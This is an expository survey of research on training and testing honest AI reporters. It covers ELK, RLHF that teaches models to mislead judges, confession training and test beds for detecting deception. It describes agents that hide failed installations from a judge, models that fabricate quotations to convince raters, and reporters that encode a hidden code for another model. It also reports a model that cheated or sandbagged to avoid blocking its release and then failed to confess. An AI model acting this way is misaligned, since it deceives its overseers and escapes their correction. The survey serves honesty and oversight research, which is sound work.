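Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what such a reward favours. In their main example, a software agent installs programs on a user's computer, and the judge reads a log of the output but can't inspect the computer. The agent can add a short instruction that discards a command's error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

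These numbers are invented. A successful installation is worth 5 to the user, no attempt 0, and a failed installation −5. A failed installation with a discarded error message is worth −6, because the user has to find the fault without it. Installations succeed 80% of the time. If the log contains nothing about the program, the judge assumes a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent never tried, which gives an expected value of −1.2.

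| Action | Average value to the user | Average value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1.2 |
| Install and log errors | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Install and discard errors | 2.8 | 3.76 |

Discarding errors is slightly worse for the user but looks best to the judge, who values each hidden failure at −1.2 instead of −6. The judge would prefer the open log only if they thought there was a more than 83% chance that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

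A suspicious judge causes a different problem. Some installers log errors but print nothing when they succeed. Suppose the agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but lowers the value of a success to 4, because the user doesn't want pages of output. The judge assigns a 30% probability that an empty log means success and a 70% probability that the agent made no attempt, so it values an empty log at 1.5.

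| Action | Average value to the user | Average value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | 1.5 |
| Install with the normal log | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Install with the detailed log | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The best action for the user now looks worst to the judge, and training favours the detailed log. A more trusting judge would make things worse. If it gave an empty log more than a 44% chance of meaning success, skipping the installation would look best, because an agent that does nothing never produces an error message.

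Lang and colleagues call the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. Write $G(s)$ for the true value of a course of events $s$, $o(s)$ for what the judge observes of it, and $B(s'\mid o)$ for the probability the judge then gives to each possible course of events $s'$. The judge's estimate is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s').$$

For a policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the judge's average estimate of it. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the judge's average overestimate, counting underestimates as zero, and $E^-(\pi)$ the judge's average underestimate, counting overestimates as zero. Compared with the policy that has the highest $J$, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher, and overjustification if its $E^-$ and $J$ are both lower.

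They prove that whenever training favours a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, at least one of these failures occurs. The reason is short. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

The favoured policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so both sides of the equation are larger for it. It must therefore have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both.

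The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy that looks best. The result also depends on the judge not knowing the policy, because an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves could estimate its average value correctly without reading any log.

Lang and colleagues leave out agents that tell the judge directly what happened, though they mention a system that assures its client that an investment is growing when it isn't. Their argument extends to reports if the report's text counts as part of the state the judge observes. Writing "The program is installed" after the installation failed would then be deceptive inflation, and giving three pages of proof to a user who needed one sentence could be overjustification.

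The researchers also tried to repair the method by modelling what judges infer from each log and using that model to work out the values behind their preferences. With simulated judges, ordinary RLHF missed the best action in all four test cases. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had discarded errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal how much the judge would object to discarding them. With real people, developers would also have to find out what each judge believes.

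### More convincing, not more correct

For a time, the main evidence that this happens with human judges came from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long stories and articles, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. The programming model earned a reward of 1 if its program passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

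People then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. The correctness of the answers barely changed with training. The table shows how often the judges approved an answer and how often they approved a wrong one.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted: before | Wrong answers accepted: after |
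|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but the judges found its inventions more convincing after training. In one case, the trained model backed a wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics. Some of the faulty programs written by the trained model passed every test the judges wrote but failed many of the benchmark's own tests.

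Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the models in the question-answering experiments were not given most of the relevant text. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training received a passage cut so short that GPT-4o judged 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable from it. In their reruns, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

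They repeated the experiment with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. With the older model it had fallen as the reward rose, so the newer model also made some difference.

These corrections remove much of the support for a claim about ordinary RLHF. Developers would not normally train a model to answer questions about a story it hasn't received. But the accidental setup shows what can happen when a scorer can judge only plausibility. When both models had the story, the same kind of reward led to more correct answers.

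Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so we still don't know whether people would accept more wrong answers from the repaired model. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut off, but they didn't retrain that model. Wen told Chandna and colleagues that limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. The published paper doesn't mention this.

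### The diamond and the camera

A judge's blind spots become a larger problem when the reporter has information that the judge lacks. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond and is operated by an AI system, often through sequences of actions too complicated for a person to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out sequences whose videos they rate highly.

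A sequence can look good because the diamond is safe, or because something has tampered with the camera so that it still shows a diamond that is gone. The two videos may be identical, but to predict the second one correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to attach a reporter to that computation and ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Training the reporter to state what the predictor has worked out is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

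More cameras would help, and the report recommends independent sensors. But it advises against relying on them for safety, because a system that searches over complicated plans might find one that fools every sensor.

The obvious way to train the reporter is to use situations that people understand. In these situations, a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is clumsy, and people can label the answers confidently. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the vault into the terms of the question. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond and outputs whether it is on the pedestal. The evaluation simulator, which they call the human simulator, calculates what a person would conclude from the predicted video.

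| What happened | What the camera shows | Judge's answer: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody entered | The diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief took the diamond | An empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| A thief took it and held a photograph in front of the lens | A crooked photograph with fingers at its edge | no | no | no |
| A thief took it and replaced the video signal | The diamond | yes | no | yes |

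If training contains only the first three situations, both reporters earn the same perfect score. They differ in the fourth, where an honest answer matters most. Adding that situation to the training data would not help if the same judge labeled it, because the judge would mark "yes" as correct and the direct translator would lose reward.

Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that would work even in the worst case, so they would propose a method and then search for any consistent scenario in which it would fail. The evaluation simulator is an example of such a failure. It gives a reason to distrust the method, but they don't predict that training will produce it, and the example doesn't show how often the method fails.

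### From the story to a theorem

Friedl and colleagues turned this scenario into a theorem with four premises.

1. The reward follows the evaluator's best guess. An answer earns 1 if it is the value that the evaluator considers most probable given what it observes, and 0 otherwise.
2. In every situation used for training, that best guess is correct.
3. In at least one situation outside training, it is wrong.
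4. Training is indifferent between robustly capable agents. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every training situation, and indifference means that training may produce any agent of this kind.

The conclusion is that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Given the premises, the proof is simple. Because the evaluator is always right in training, a reward for true answers and a reward for answers the evaluator believes would favour the same policies during training. An agent that pursues either reward is robustly capable. By the fourth premise, training may produce either agent, and by the third, the two rewards differ somewhere outside training. In one of the paper's examples, an agent labels computer code as correct or faulty. Engineers label the training examples without error, but they would overlook a cleverly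 hidden fault. Their labels fit both an agent that detects such faults and one that predicts what the engineers would overlook.

A companion theorem covers the case where the evaluator already makes mistakes during training. If the agent can learn how those mistakes arise, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This conclusion is stronger than "may be" because the two kinds of reporter no longer earn the same reward. Suppose 5% of the training photos show a cold mug with glare that the judge mistakes for steam. A reporter that always gives the true answer earns 0.95 on average, and one that gives the judge's answer earns 1.

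Random mistakes are less harmful. If the judge knows the answer but presses the wrong button at random 5% of the time, true answers also earn 0.95 on average, but no policy can earn more. Friedl and colleagues therefore distinguish systematic mistakes from noise. Many labels from careless people may be safer for training than fewer from careful people who share a misconception.

The theorems explain why developers can't simply reward true answers and expect honest ones. That would work if an infallible checker existed, because an agent rewarded for the truth does best by giving the answer it considers most probable. With enough information and capability, its honest answers are also true. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues build on an earlier result that an agent that adapts almost perfectly to every change in its environment must have an almost accurate causal model of that environment.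 Above some level of capability, the model assigns the true value a probability of more than half, so the agent's best guess is correct.

This last result assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent can't be mistaken about what it observes. It also assumes that the best policy changes when the probabilities in the environment change, and that the answer doesn't affect the reward by changing the world. The last assumption excludes the reporter in the grid room, whose sentence earned a reward through the object that the robot picked up.

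### Which premises can fail?

The paper's abstract claims more than the theorem about error-free training proves. The abstract says that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents. Real training methods are probably not indifferent, because gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters, reaches some networks more easily than others with the same training score. If gradient descent reliably favoured direct translators, the fourth premise would be false and the theorem would not apply.

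Nobody has shown that a reporter that translates the predictor's representation of the scene is simpler than one that simulates the judge. Christiano and colleagues thought this was plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already computed what is happening and translating the result may be the easiest way to answer. But if the predictor represents the vault in terms very unlike ours, the translation could be complicated. Simulating a judge might then be easier, especially for a network that has learned from human writing how people draw conclusions. Which reporter is simpler probably depends on the predictor, the judge and the question.

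The first premise fails when the reward comes from something other than the evaluator's opinion. If it depends on whether the coffee turns out as reported, the reporter gains nothing by predicting what a judge would have inferred from the steam. Better instruments also reduce the problem. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846. Friedl and colleagues use this case to show that a latent fact can become observable, but they don't expect every fact of interest to do so.

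Another objection, which Chandna and colleagues raise about RLHF, is that a policy doesn't automatically learn whatever its reward would favour. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how far a policy acts on that incentive under standard training. The objection has some force because a reporter learns only from reports it has produced. If a false report would please the judge but the reporter produces it only once in 1,000 attempts, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the policy gradient is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 when the true and false reports are equally likely.

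This delays learning but doesn't prevent it, because each time the false report is rewarded, the reporter produces it more often. It also doesn't help in the training that Christiano and colleagues describe, where the reporter learns from labelled answers. There, a wrong label trains the reporter away from the true answer even if the reporter has never produced the false one.

The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It is useful for identifying what a proposed solution has to change. A developer can collect labels where the judge is right and the simulator would be wrong, but only in situations that the judge understands better than the simulated judge does. Otherwise, something besides the labels has to favour the direct translator.

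### Rewarding reports for being useful to another model

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the ELK report, offered prizes for ideas of this kind. According to its *ELK prize results*, the centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. It grouped the proposals by the scenarios in which they would fail.

One group started from the two situations in which the camera shows the same diamond. An evaluation simulator gives the same answers in both, while a direct translator doesn't, so developers could reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It would pick a situation at random from those compatible with the video and answer as if that one were real, so its answers would vary without tracking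 the truth.

The most common prize-winning idea was to require the variation in the reporter's answers to be useful. A second model uses the answers for a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activations, predicting later observations or protecting the sensors, and the reporter earns a reward if its answers help. True statements about the vault should help a lot, while random answers would be hard to use, especially for a second model with limited computing power. The reconstruction reward for describing a language model's activations is a later example of this idea.

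The counterexample is a hidden code. A reporter can choose between phrasings with the same meaning, and the second model can learn what each choice signals. It can also answer questions falsely in order to transmit more information. Suppose thefts that the camera doesn't show occur in 1% of cases. A true yes-or-no answer about the diamond then carries

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01-0.99\log_2 0.99\approx0.08$$

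bits of information on average. If the reporter instead uses "yes" and "no" equally often to signal some other fact about the predictor's state, the same answer can carry a full bit, about twelve times as much. A person who asks about the diamond would get a useless reply, but the second model would find it very informative.

Some proposals tried to close these channels by removing differences in wording, allowing only short answers, or requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The centre replied that a reporter could still encode information in its answers about facts that the observations leave open. In an extreme case, it could describe events on the far side of the moon, which would never contradict its other answers. Developers could exclude irrelevant questions, but the video also leaves open whether something has tampered with the camera, so a reporter could use that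 answer for its code too. The centre was less certain of this scenario than of the simple code, because such a code might be too hard to compute, and it gave prizes to proposals that failed only in this scenario.

In the experiments on activations, paraphrasing the reports revealed little sign of a code in their wording, but reports that were largely implausible helped the reconstructor almost as much as ordinary ones.

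Other prize-winning proposals would penalise the reporter if its answers changed abruptly when the situation barely changed. Suppose a thief raises a screen showing a picture of the diamond, faster on each attempt, until the movement fits between two frames of the video. What happens in the vault changes very little between attempts, so a direct translator should give much the same answer each time. An evaluation simulator would switch from "no" to "yes" as soon as the movement disappeared from the video. But the penalty requires a measure of how much the situation has changed, and the predictor's internal state may not provide one. For example, if the predictor represented the vault in sentences, adding the word "not" would barely change the representation but would make it describe a very different situation.

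These proposals and their counterexamples are thought experiments. A counterexample shows that a reward can favour a bad reporter under some assumptions, but we would have to train a network to see whether it would learn to report that way.

### A separate reward for admitting mistakes

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early proof of concept for a more limited kind of reporter, which describes the model's own conduct. After answering a request, the model receives a second instruction to write a "confession" about whether the answer did what it was supposed to do. Another language model acts as the judge and scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it earned by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

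According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained GPT-5 with this procedure 25% of the time and with ordinary task training the rest of the time. A confession lists the objectives a good answer should have met and assesses each one. It also lists uncertainties and judgement calls.

The judge can make mistakes, so the model could in principle learn to deceive it with confessions as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect this to be less of a problem than deceptive answers. Suppose a real solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance of passing without solving the task. The trick earns more. For the confession, let $v$ be the probability that the judge accepts an honest admission and $f$ the probability that it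 accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more whenever

$$v>f.$$

If the judge accepts half of all false denials, a model that has cheated does better by admitting it only if the judge accepts more than half of admissions. This should often be the case, because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated, and checking one named fault is easier than searching an entire answer for unknown ones.

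Like the frozen listener in the grid room, the judge doesn't have to be reliable, but here the true report has an advantage because an honest confession can contain evidence.

An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports the argument. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model began to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge became worse at detecting violations. The same weak model judged the confessions, yet when answers violated the rule, the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. In one example, the model confessed that its answer had not met the word counts, even though the answer included the false numbers.

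The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that in OpenAI's stress tests, the model broke a rule and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. This rate is low, but OpenAI was testing its own model, and it counted only the kinds of misbehaviour that its testers had defined in advance.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference, since most confessions were already correct. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to mark an objective as failed because of the misbehaviour, whereas the untrained model's confessions more often expressed uncertainty about whether the misbehaviour had occurred. Results differed between tests and got worse on a test of sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose. That test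 was mainly meant to reveal the model's motive, which was to avoid a score that would have prevented its release. In most of the missed cases, the confession disclosed the wrong answers but omitted this motive.

Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor, a model that looks for certain influences on another model's answers. In many cases, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning text the other model had written before answering, though in some cases confessions helped. Barak and colleagues point out that many of these tests were about the influence of a hint or a bias rather than wrongdoing, so they weren't ideal for confessions. Confessions do work for models that write no reasoning text, but their fixed format may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

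Confessions were also less reliable when a failure came from real confusion than when the misbehaviour was intentional. One would expect this from a reward for honesty, because a model that miscounts without noticing can give a false confession that is a sincere mistake.

The method doesn't need correct answers for training, so developers can use it alongside almost any task. But it does need a judge that can check a fault once the model has admitted it. If the model confesses that its answer has the wrong number of words, the judge can count them. But the judge may have nothing to check when the model reports that the diamond is gone from a vault whose camera still shows it. If the judge trusts the camera, it will accept the false report more often than the true one, and a separate reward for honesty will then favour the evaluation simulator.

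## How can one tell whether a trained reporter is honest?

Suppose a reporter has labelled 300 mugs of coffee as hot or cold, and a thermometer has confirmed every label. This shows that those 300 reports were accurate. It is also evidence that the next report will be accurate, though weaker evidence if the next coffee is in a steel flask and all the others were in china mugs. But it doesn't establish that the reporter is honest, in the sense of reporting what its own model of the world makes most probable. If the judges in training would also have been right about all 300 mugs, an evaluation simulator would have given the same answers.

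Many users only need a reporter to be accurate on cases like those tested. Honesty matters when nobody can check the report, as with the diamond whose camera may show a false picture. The tests below differ in whether they support claims of accuracy or honesty. If developers also use a test as a training reward, it is no longer independent evidence for either claim.

### Comparing reports with an answer key

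In a simulator, the team can mark the reports against the true state. If each report is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, then $n$ independent checks find no error with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For an error rate of 1% and 300 checks, this is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049.$$

A reporter with a 1% error rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 checks without an error, so 300 error-free checks put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. After $n$ error-free checks, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. A single error among the 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

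The bound on the error rate holds only if the checks are independent, and ten reports from one episode do not count as ten independent checks. It also holds only for cases from the same distribution as the tested ones, so three hundred correct reports on kitchens in daylight do not limit the error rate at night. Comparing reports with an answer key also doesn't show why they were right.

### Changing one fact at a time

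A reporter can give correct answers by relying on a cue that usually accompanies the fact. If every hot mug in training was also full, the reporter may have learned to detect full mugs instead of hot ones. To find out, researchers can change only the temperature and check that only the temperature report changes. They can then pour out most of the coffee without cooling the rest and check that the temperature report stays the same.

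It also helps to separate a fact from its measurement. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a reporter answers questions about the weather using a station's instruments, but the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. A capable reporter that learns of the fault should estimate the wind from the other instruments, while one that merely passes on the gauge's reading will keep reporting calm weather. If nothing in the reporter's input indicates the fault, however, the wrong report is a sincere mistake.

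This test covers only the cues somebody thought to vary. It also can't rule out an evaluation simulator, because a judge who notices the change would expect the report to change too.

### Fresh listeners and unrewarded facts

One test is to give the reports to a fresh listener, a person or model that took no part in the training. If the reporter and its partner have developed a private code, the fresh listener will do much worse than the partner. In one case, people could only guess from reports that worked 98% of the time for a co-trained network. The fresh listener may also do badly because it is bad at the task, so the team should also give it some correct reports written by people. The test doesn't expose fluent false reports, which a fresh listener will accept as readily as true ones.

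Another test is to ask the reporter about facts that never affected its reward. Friedl and colleagues explain why this matters by comparing a reporter with a bidder in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer then hands over the object to the winner. A reporter in use is not rewarded for its answers, so its honesty has to carry over from training without that incentive.

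Correct answers about unrewarded facts are good evidence that the reporter has learned more than the details that earned reward. Wrong answers are harder to interpret, because a reporter that gets the colour of a mug wrong may never have learned to distinguish colours.

### Cases where the judge is wrong

Researchers need cases in which they know more than the judge to tell a direct translator from an evaluation simulator. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes an approach called sandwiching, in which training can use only labels from non-experts or from people working under some handicap, and experts evaluate the result. For example, the judges in training might see the vault through one camera, while the researchers have a second camera that the judges don't know about.

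A reporter that repeats the judges' mistakes fails this test. One that reports the truth is not simulating those judges, but it may be simulating someone better informed, such as a person who can see the footage from both cameras. Its answers could then be wrong when both cameras are misleading.

### Reading the model's internals

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a fact from a network's activations. If a report is wrong but the probe still finds the right answer, the network had the information and the report left it out. If the probe finds nothing, the mistake may be sincere, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. Bazzani and Mossing used generated descriptions of activations to examine language models that keep a secret word. The word appeared far more often in descriptions of activations from the start of the model's reply than in those from anywhere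 else.

Agreement between probe and report doesn't prove honesty either, since both may follow what a judge would conclude. And a probe shows only that the information is available, not that the network treats it as true.

| Test | What a pass counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden answer key | Frequent errors on similar cases | Errors on other kinds of case |
| Changing one fact | Reliance on a cue that usually accompanies the fact | Cues that nobody varied |
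| Fresh listener | A private code | Fluent false reports |
| Unrewarded facts | Accuracy limited to what earned reward | Facts that are harder to perceive |
| Judge known to be wrong | Simulation of that judge | Simulation of a better-informed judge |
| Model internals | Failure to pass on information that the probe can read | Information that the probe misses, and whether the model treats it as true |

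### Testing the near-the-wall reporter

Dasgupta and colleagues published a curve of task success for the reporter in the grid room, but they published no results from these tests. A team could use the following protocol to run the tests on such a reporter after training.

The room is 11 by 11 squares, with 81 free squares inside its outer ring of wall. If the tee counts as close when it is directly next to the wall, it would be close on 32 of them.

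1. Draw 300 new rooms at random, take one sentence from each, and compare it with the coordinates. Use pictures that show the tee and its surroundings, because otherwise the reporter can only guess. A reporter that always output "far" would be right about 60% of the time, so a high score alone means little. Even a perfect score says little about corners. Only about 15 of the 300 tees will be in one, and 15 checks without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. If corners matter, they need 300 checks of their own.

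2. Build pairs of rooms that differ only in whether the tee is next to the wall or one square further in. The sentence should change. Then leave the tee where it is and change its colour, the other objects or the robot's position, and the sentence should stay the same. The robot's position is the most important of these. In training, the robot had to go to the tee to find out whether it was near the wall, so its own distance from the wall was almost as good a cue as the tee's. A reporter that had learned this cue could pass the random check and then fail when the robot stood in the centre of the room with the tee four squares away, against the wall.

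3. Test unfamiliar conditions. Dasgupta and colleagues evaluated their system on combinations of colour, texture and shape that had not occurred in training, although each colour, texture and shape had. A harder test would use a larger room, or add an inner wall, which the original rooms didn't have. If the tee stands beside an inner wall and the reporter outputs "far", it has learned something narrower than the English word "wall". Each new condition needs its own set of checks.

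4. Give the sentences to a different language model or to a person, along with the task. This adds little here, because both sentences have a fixed English meaning that the answer key already tests. It would matter for a reporter that writes its own sentences.

5. Use tasks in which the sentence makes no difference, such as picking up the circle whether or not the tee is close to the wall. The network has an encoder for instructions, so its output might depend on whether anything is at stake. If accuracy falls, the team should also try some equally odd instructions in which the sentence does matter, to check that the wording alone didn't cause the fall.

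6. Find tasks on which the Planner makes mistakes. Nobody judged the sentences in training, but the Planner's errors could have misled the reporter in a similar way. The team can query the frozen Planner with both sentences and collect the tasks in which the true sentence leads to the wrong object and the false one to the right object. A truthful reporter will output the true sentence anyway.

7. Train a linear probe on the network's memory to predict whether the tee is close, and apply it to rooms in which the sentence was wrong. The team should train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. In such a simple picture, the answer might be easy to read from almost any network, and then the probe's success would reveal nothing about what this one had learned.

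If the reporter passes the first three tests, the team has good reason to trust it in rooms of the kinds tested. The task descriptions on which the Planner fails are the best test of whether the reporter learned to describe the room or to obtain the reward, but they may be rare. The larger Planner inferred correctly 96% of the time in the earlier experiments, so a team might have to search through many tasks to find a few hundred failures.

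### Test beds with known answers

To check whether such tests work, researchers need models or data for which they know the right result. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the story of the diamond into short computer programs. A vault starts with a diamond in it, a robber and a protector act on it, and three measurements then check the vault's maximum shine, maximum hardness and printed description. In some programs, all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there when it is gone.

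The detector learns from 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones without correct labels. About a tenth of the untrusted programs are misleading on all three measurements. Among programs whose measurements all indicate a diamond, the detector has to give higher scores to those that really contain one. The usual metric is AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real diamond gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

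One technique uses cases in which the measurements disagree. Something unusual has happened in these cases, and a probe can learn to recognise signs of it in a model's activations. The researchers then apply the probe to cases in which the measurements agree. On a second dataset, stories about an AI system that has to meet a profit target, this technique did better than any other but scored well below a probe trained on the true labels. On a dataset of computer functions with test cases, no technique closed much of the gap to the probe trained on true labels. On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to that probe. Roger and colleagues consider these programs their least realistic dataset, and they wrote the misleading cases themselves instead of training a model to produce them.

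Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model that sees Bob's name should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. With Alice, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so the training labels could stand for either. Direct translators and evaluation simulators pose the same problem. On the prompts with Bob, probes in the middle layers usually still found the correct answer, but some in later layers followed the model's output instead.

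Results are shares of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's mistakes and one trained on the truth:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The best method recovered 89% of this gap. When the probe was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. This result is more relevant because people can label only the questions they can answer.

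Performance also depended on the task and the wording. On the hard questions, the best method recovered 92% of the gap when the task was to judge whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, but 40% when it was school science. For one model, varying the form of the questions lowered the average over all methods from 63% to 41%. Another method needs almost no labels because it looks for answers that are consistent between a statement and its negation. Its supposed advantage was that it could use unlabelled questions, but it recovered only 15% when it learned from all the questions, compared with 54% when it learned from Alice's easy ones.

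Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that needs no examples of false answers. It learns what the probes' outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions and measures how unusual a new case is. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such an alarm indicates that something in the model has changed, but it doesn't supply the right answer.

Newer test beds use models that hide a particular piece of knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Methods that used only the model's text and methods that used its internals were both effective at finding the word. The researchers call this a proof of concept.

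In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made the models use their secrets. In one setting, the model writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. An auditing model then tries to guess the secret using different techniques. In every setting, the most effective techniques gave the audited model the opening words of a reply and let it continue. Because the audited model's other replies depend on the secret, the researchers have evidence that it knows the secret besides their intention to plant it.

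Two 2026 tests by Bazzani and Mossing use known facts about the model's own behaviour. In one, Qwen3-8B receives 31 multiple-choice questions, and a black square marks the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model chooses that wrong option, the hint caused the mistake if the model answers correctly without the mark, but not if it gives the same wrong answer again. A judge reads a description of the model's activation at the last mark and tries to tell which kind of mistake the model made. Neither longer training nor richer input made the descriptions much more useful to the judge. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

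In the other test, a tool that the model needs is broken, and the model invents the missing fact without saying so. The judge looks for signs in the activation descriptions that the model represents the fact as invented. It raised a false alarm for about 1% of transcripts without an invention. At that rate, if one transcript in 1,000 contained an invention, there would be about ten false alarms for each real case, even if the judge caught every invention. The results also varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare different versions of their method.

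In most of these test beds, researchers planted the behaviour, so a detector might pick up traces of the planting. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using models that are already censored instead.

### Does the model believe something else?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) object in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so applying the label requires a claim about the model's beliefs. Their main concern is strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, but they argue that the same difficulty affects any test for statements a model knows to be false.

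Training may have taught the quirky models, for example, to contradict what they represent as true, or it may have taught them that the name Bob changes which answer is right. Some prompts ask whether *Bob thinks* that a city is in the northern hemisphere, so a model that gives Bob's usual wrong answer could be reporting his opinion correctly. A probe trained on the true labels can read the correct answer almost as well from prompts with Bob (0.862) as from prompts with Alice (0.867), but this doesn't settle the question, because a model that correctly reports Bob's opinion could also represent the right answer.

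Smith and colleagues found similar ambiguities in larger models. In one existing honesty test, the model is told that it is an agent guarding a secret facility, and the President asks it about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. But when the system prompt had simply said that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think this prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake and not a lie.

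One proposed remedy is to label reports using the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the report can usually be labelled dishonest. But this method would label a deceptive report honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention the deception. Another proposed remedy is to plant a belief by training a model on invented documents. Smith and colleagues reply that researchers must still find out whether the model has accepted the belief. They cite work by Slocum and colleagues in which models accepted some planted beliefs but did not accept others, especially implausible ones.

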